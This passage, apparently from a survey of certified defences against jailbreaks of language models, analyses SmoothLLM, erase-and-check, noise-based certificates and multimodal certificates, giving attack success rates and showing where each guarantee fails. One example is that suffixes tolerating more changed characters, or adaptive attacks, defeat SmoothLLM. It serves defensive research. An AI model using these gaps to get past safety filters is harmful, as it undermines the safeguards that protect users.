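Without a defence, the best-known suffix attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2, two openly available models. SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of each prompt, with characters replaced at random in each copy.

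The guarantee is of a different kind from the certificates for images. It assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails if and only if at least k of the suffix's characters change. Robey and colleagues then calculate h, the chance that a random copy changes at least k suffix characters. The chance that SmoothLLM returns a harmless reply is the chance that at least half the copies do so:

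Σ C(N, t) · h^t · (1 − h)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N (for even N).

In the paper's tests on Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the characters alters 16, about nine of them in the suffix. The table applies the formula to this prompt with 10 copies.

| k | One copy stops the jailbreak | The vote stops the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
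| 2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 12 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 17 or more | 0% | 0% |

The formula gives near-certain protection for the values of k that Robey and colleagues plot (2, 5 and 8), but almost none for suffixes that tolerate slightly more changed characters. The defender cannot choose k, because it depends on the attack. A suffix that still works after 16 characters are changed defeats this setting every time without contradicting the theorem.

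The assumption is also too strong if read literally. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), which proposes a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM, applies it to every suffix that differs from the original in at least k places. Two successful suffixes of the same length that differ in at least k places are therefore enough to refute it. The calculation needs only the weaker claim that random changes almost always break the attack. Robey and colleagues measured this for the suffixes they had, but those measurements cannot guarantee that it holds for future attacks.

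Robey and colleagues also attacked SmoothLLM with suffixes optimised against a simplified version of it, and these worked no better than ordinary ones. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger attack with full knowledge of the defence, and models protected by SmoothLLM then refused only 62% to 68% of 50 harmful requests. The judge looked for typical refusal wording, so it may have counted some garbled but harmless replies as failures. But Chen and colleagues warn that randomness makes attacks harder to find, as it did for the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, so the true refusal rate is probably lower.

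SmoothLLM makes the model somewhat less useful. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues propose a variant that avoids most of this loss. It treats a prompt as a jailbreak only if every copy jailbreaks the model, and otherwise returns the reply to the unaltered prompt. They report similar robustness, but their description must be incomplete, because the variant as described would return the model's reply to the original attack if the attack failed on even one copy.

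### Erase-and-check: certifying harmful prompts only

A safety filter that reads the prompt instead of the reply avoids the problem of the fooled judge. The guarantee only needs to protect the label "harmful", because attackers want to remove that label and few people would try to make a harmless prompt look harmful.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built their method, erase-and-check, on this asymmetry. It uses no noise and takes no vote. It deletes tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads, and works as follows against a suffix of up to d tokens:

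1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check also flags the attacked request, whatever the suffix contains. Its certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on them.

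Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small text classifier they trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests, though with a sample that size its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.5%. Without erase-and-check, a 12-token suffix was enough to get every harmful request past DistilBERT.

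The same reasoning covers other kinds of insertion, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a submitted prompt of 40 tokens and d = 20, the filter runs 21 times against suffixes and 611 times against a single block inserted anywhere. If the attacker may scatter the 20 tokens through the prompt, the filter has to run about 620 billion times. With DistilBERT as the filter, Kumar and colleagues could certify against six scattered tokens, taking 28 seconds per prompt.

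More checks also mean more false refusals, because a single mistaken flag rejects a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly and independently flagged one version in a thousand, 21 checks would reject 2% of harmless prompts and 611 would reject 46%. Erase-and-check with Llama 2 labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, but its accuracy fell faster for inserted blocks, so Kumar and colleagues stopped at a length of 12. DistilBERT stayed above 98% at every length up to 30, probably because its training included shortened harmless prompts.

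The harmless prompts were 520 requests that ChatGPT had written for the test. Real users also ask questions that become alarming when cut short, such as how burglars open locks and how to stop them. The certificate also covers only attacks that add text to a harmful request without rewording it.

### Token changes as a knapsack problem

Chen and colleagues returned to random noise to certify safety detectors, which are language models instructed to label a prompt harmful or safe. The noise replaces each token with probability β, using either a random token from the vocabulary or a blank marker. The certificate gives a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that the detector flags after an attacker changes up to d tokens.

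To find it, they consider every possible noisy copy. Each copy has one probability of arising from the original prompt and another of arising from the attacked prompt. The user knows only that the flagged copies have a total probability of pA under the original prompt. In the worst case, the flagged copies are as unlikely as possible under the attacked prompt. Finding this case is the same as filling a knapsack of capacity pA with the lowest total value, where a copy's size is its probability under the original prompt and its value is its probability under the attacked one. The solution is to take copies in increasing order of value per unit of size, which is the method Cohen and colleagues used in their proof for Gaussian noise.

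If the last item does not fit, the solver can include part of it, but only when the detector returns a score. A detector that only answers yes or no gives a slightly larger bound and requires a slower algorithm. There are a huge number of possible copies, but many share the same ratio of cost to size, so the solver can handle them in groups.

Using the blank marker gives the masking bound for text classifiers, where each token is hidden independently with probability β. If the attacker changes d tokens, at least pA − (1 − β^d) of the copies are still flagged, where β^d is the chance that the noise hides all the changed tokens.

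The main difference from those classifiers is the threshold. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to images and uses Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.000046 instead of one half. The smoothed detector therefore labels a prompt harmful if the underlying detector flags more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies. Suppose the noise hides 90% of the tokens and the detector flags all 10,000 copies. A majority rule would certify the label against six changed tokens, while the low threshold would certify it against about 70. If the detector flags only 99% of the copies, the low threshold would certify against about 40.

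The measured values are far lower, probably because the detectors flag too few copies when the noise is that heavy. On AdvBench, Chen and colleagues certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. They certified a detector based on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41, but only when the attacker can change nothing outside a padded region at the end. This restriction works in a test because the researcher knows where the request ends. A submitted prompt doesn't mark that point, so a deployed filter would need another way to decide which tokens to randomise.

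The low threshold has two further drawbacks. The filter rejects a harmless prompt if slightly more than one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks harmful, so false refusals are a concern here too. The low threshold also requires more computation, because the certificate guarantees that the flagged share stays above the threshold, but the filter must sample enough copies to detect it. If an attack pushes the share almost down to the threshold, a sample of 10,000 copies has only a 37% chance of containing a flagged copy. Raising that chance to 99% takes 100,000 copies of every prompt the filter receives.

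### Two larger claims with gaps in their proofs

CluCERT, by Wang and colleagues, certifies a model's answers against word replacements. They used ChatGPT-3.5, which they could only query, with 1,000 noisy copies per text and a failure probability of 5%. The answers were sentiment labels (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and final numbers in school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table shows the average certified radius in words for three methods, all of which first shortened the text in the same way.

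| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Besides the weakness in its synonym step, CluCERT counts votes in a way that the proof does not allow. It groups the noisy copies by meaning and counts only those in the largest group. If 600 of 1,000 copies fall in that group and 570 of them give the winning answer, the method records 95% of the vote. But the proof applies to all 1,000 copies, and only 57% of those are known to have given that answer. The paper's theorem that grouping enlarges the radius assumes that grouping raises the winner's true share of the vote.

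The bound also uses the same shortcut as the RanMASK certificate, replacing a worst-case factor with the winner's vote share. Even a valid certificate can guarantee an error in mathematics, as it can in sentiment classification, because changing one number in a problem should usually change the answer. The paper's summary mentions jailbreak defence, but its experiments cover only classification and mathematics.

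Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, claim much larger radii. Their attacker may change tokens in the user's message but not in the fixed text the application places around it. Each noisy copy keeps a random subset of the user's tokens and masks the rest from the model's attention. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests in these incomplete prompts, then took a majority vote over 100,000 copies. With 70% of the tokens kept, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens and, in another table, a median of 8.

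The theorem behind these numbers contains an error. Let ρ be the chance that a noisy copy includes none of the changed tokens. The proof establishes that the prediction is safe if the gap between the top two vote shares exceeds 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the correct condition requires ρ above one half. When the copies keep 70% of the tokens, ρ is 30% for a single changed token, so no prompt can get a certificate. The next table compares the reported medians with the largest radius that the correct condition allows for a unanimous vote.

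| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest valid radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |

The reported figures do not follow from the faulty formula either. With 70% of the tokens kept, the formula allows at most seven changed tokens when all 100,000 copies agree. The paper also calls its certificate deterministic, although it depends on random sampling.

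The measured protection against existing attacks does not depend on the theorem. Cheng and colleagues report that the success rate of a leading suffix attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. But they list the same defended model's accuracy on a general knowledge test as 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, so their other measurements also need independent confirmation.

### Certificates for images and text together

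A vision-language model answers questions about images, so an attacker can change pixels as well as words. The simplest approach is to keep the text fixed, add Gaussian noise to the image, judge the model's replies and apply Cohen and colleagues' formula to the results. Delattre and colleagues say that earlier work of this kind, including that of Seferis and colleagues, effectively treats the model as a vision model.

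These models are slow, so using fewer noisy copies saves a lot of time. Seferis and colleagues claim that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough. As with image classifiers, a cut of that size reduces the certified radius much more when the vote is nearly unanimous than when it is split.

Delattre and colleagues certify against an attacker who adds up to d tokens to the text and alters the image by up to r in L2 norm. Their example is a safety filter that receives an image and a caption, each harmless alone but hateful together. Separate certificates for the image and the text cannot simply be combined into a joint one, because each assumes that the other input is unchanged. An attacker who alters both can use each change to reduce the same share of votes.

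Their proof fills a knapsack with pairs of noisy texts and noisy images, ordered by how much likelier each pair becomes after the attack. Because the image noise is continuous, a single cut-off always fills the knapsack exactly, and the solver never has to split an item. With blank-marker noise, their theorem reduces to a short formula for the lowest share of copies still flagged:

β^d · Φ(Φ⁻¹((pA − 1 + β^d) / β^d) − r/σ).

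Delattre and colleagues instead replace tokens at random, which they found works better for suffixes, but the formula shows how the two changes work against each other. The table applies the formula with pA = 0.99, β = 0.25 and the low threshold.

| Changed tokens | Largest certified image change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2σ |
| 1 | 5.3σ |
| 2 | 4.2σ |
| 3 | 2.4σ |
| 4 | none |

The threshold accounts for much of the image radius. In the first row, a majority rule would certify only 2.3σ. An input that the filter flags on just half of its noisy copies still gets a radius of 3.9σ, so these radii are not comparable with the certified radii of image classifiers.

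Delattre and colleagues put a denoiser in front of LLaVA-Guard, a published safety model, and used 10,000 noisy copies of each input. They assembled 400 pairs of images and captions that are harmful only in combination. The average certificate covered 3.07 added tokens. With one added token, it also covered an image change of 3.76, compared with 3.99 for an image-only certificate. These averages include only the 100 pairs for which at least one method gave a certificate. Counting the other 300 as zero brings the token average below one.

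When the attacker could change any token instead of only adding tokens at the end, the average was 0.33. At five or more added tokens, almost no pair had a certificate, whatever the size of the image change. The researchers also tested the method on a broader safety benchmark of 1,680 samples, but only 7.5% of them were harmful only in combination.

Stronger text noise certifies more tokens on fewer inputs. The average was 2.29 tokens on 82.35% of the examples with β = 0.1, and 8.00 tokens on 41.18% with β = 1. At β = 1, the noise replaces the entire suffix, so the suffix's original content cannot affect the result, and 8.00 is probably the length of the longest suffix tested. All the percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/17, which suggests a sample of 17 examples or a small multiple of 17.

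A full certificate took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for an image-only certificate. A faster version that estimates the vote once took 44 seconds but reduced the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 in that comparison.

### Certified changes and the length of real attacks

Kumar and colleagues report that the suffixes in the best-known automated attack are about 20 tokens long. This is consistent with the average lengths Robey and colleagues measured, which were 95 characters for Llama 2 and 106 for Vicuna. The table compares the certified sizes with the 20-token figure.

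| Method | What the attacker may do | Certified size |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, DistilBERT | Add a suffix | 30 tokens |
| Erase-and-check, DistilBERT | Scatter added tokens | 6 tokens |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o | Replace any tokens | 2.02 tokens on average |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Change a padded region at the end | 6.41 tokens on average |
| Delattre and colleagues | Add a suffix, image unchanged or altered | 3.07 tokens on average |
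| Delattre and colleagues | Replace any tokens, image unchanged or altered | 0.33 tokens on average |

Only erase-and-check covers a 20-token suffix, and it does so by checking every possible end point instead of using noise. Noise-based methods certify between a third of a token and about six tokens, although certificates for added and replaced tokens protect against different attacks. Chen and colleagues doubt that noise could do much better against long suffixes. They point out that 20 tokens can change what a request means, so a detector may have good reason to change its answer.

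Some attacks rewrite the whole request in ordinary language, changing most of its words, so none of these certificates apply. SmoothLLM halved the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Its formula applies only to suffixes, so it does not cover these results.
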